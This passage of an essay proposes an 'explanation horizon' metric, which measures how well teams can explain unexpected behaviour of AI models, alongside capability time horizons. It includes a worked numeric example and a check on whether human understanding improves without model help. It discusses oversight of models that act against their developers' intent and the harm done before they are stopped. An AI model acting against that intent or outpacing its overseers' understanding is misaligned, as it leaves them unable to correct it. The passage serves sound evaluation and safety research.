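Measuring understanding on the same scale as capability would make it easier to tell whether any of this was working. Researchers could define an explanation horizon, analogous to METR's time horizon, as the length of task, in skilled human time, for which a team with a fixed budget can correctly explain a model's unexpected behaviour half the time.

Each year the team would get transcripts of the newest models doing something their developers did not intend, on tasks of different lengths. The team might have one week for each case and full access to the model. It would then predict how the model would behave if researchers changed particular evidence, instructions or activations, and an independent group would run those experiments. An explanation would count only if the team's predictions were clearly better than those of people who had read only the transcript.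 Without this requirement, a plausible but false explanation would raise the score.

Suppose the time horizon is 27 hours and the explanation horizon is 3 hours, and a year later they are 270 and 60. The ratio between them has fallen from 9 to 4.5, so understanding has grown faster than capability. But the difference has risen from 24 hours to 210, so the team would fail to explain unexpected behaviour more than half the time on a wider range of tasks than before. The ratio shows whether the methods are catching up, but safety depends more on the tasks between the two horizons and how much harm a model can do in them before anyone stops it.

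The team should be free to use models, since it would use them in real investigations. Afterwards, its members should answer new questions about the case without a model. If their score with models rose every year while their score without them stayed the same, the models would be getting better at explaining machines, but people's understanding would not be improving.
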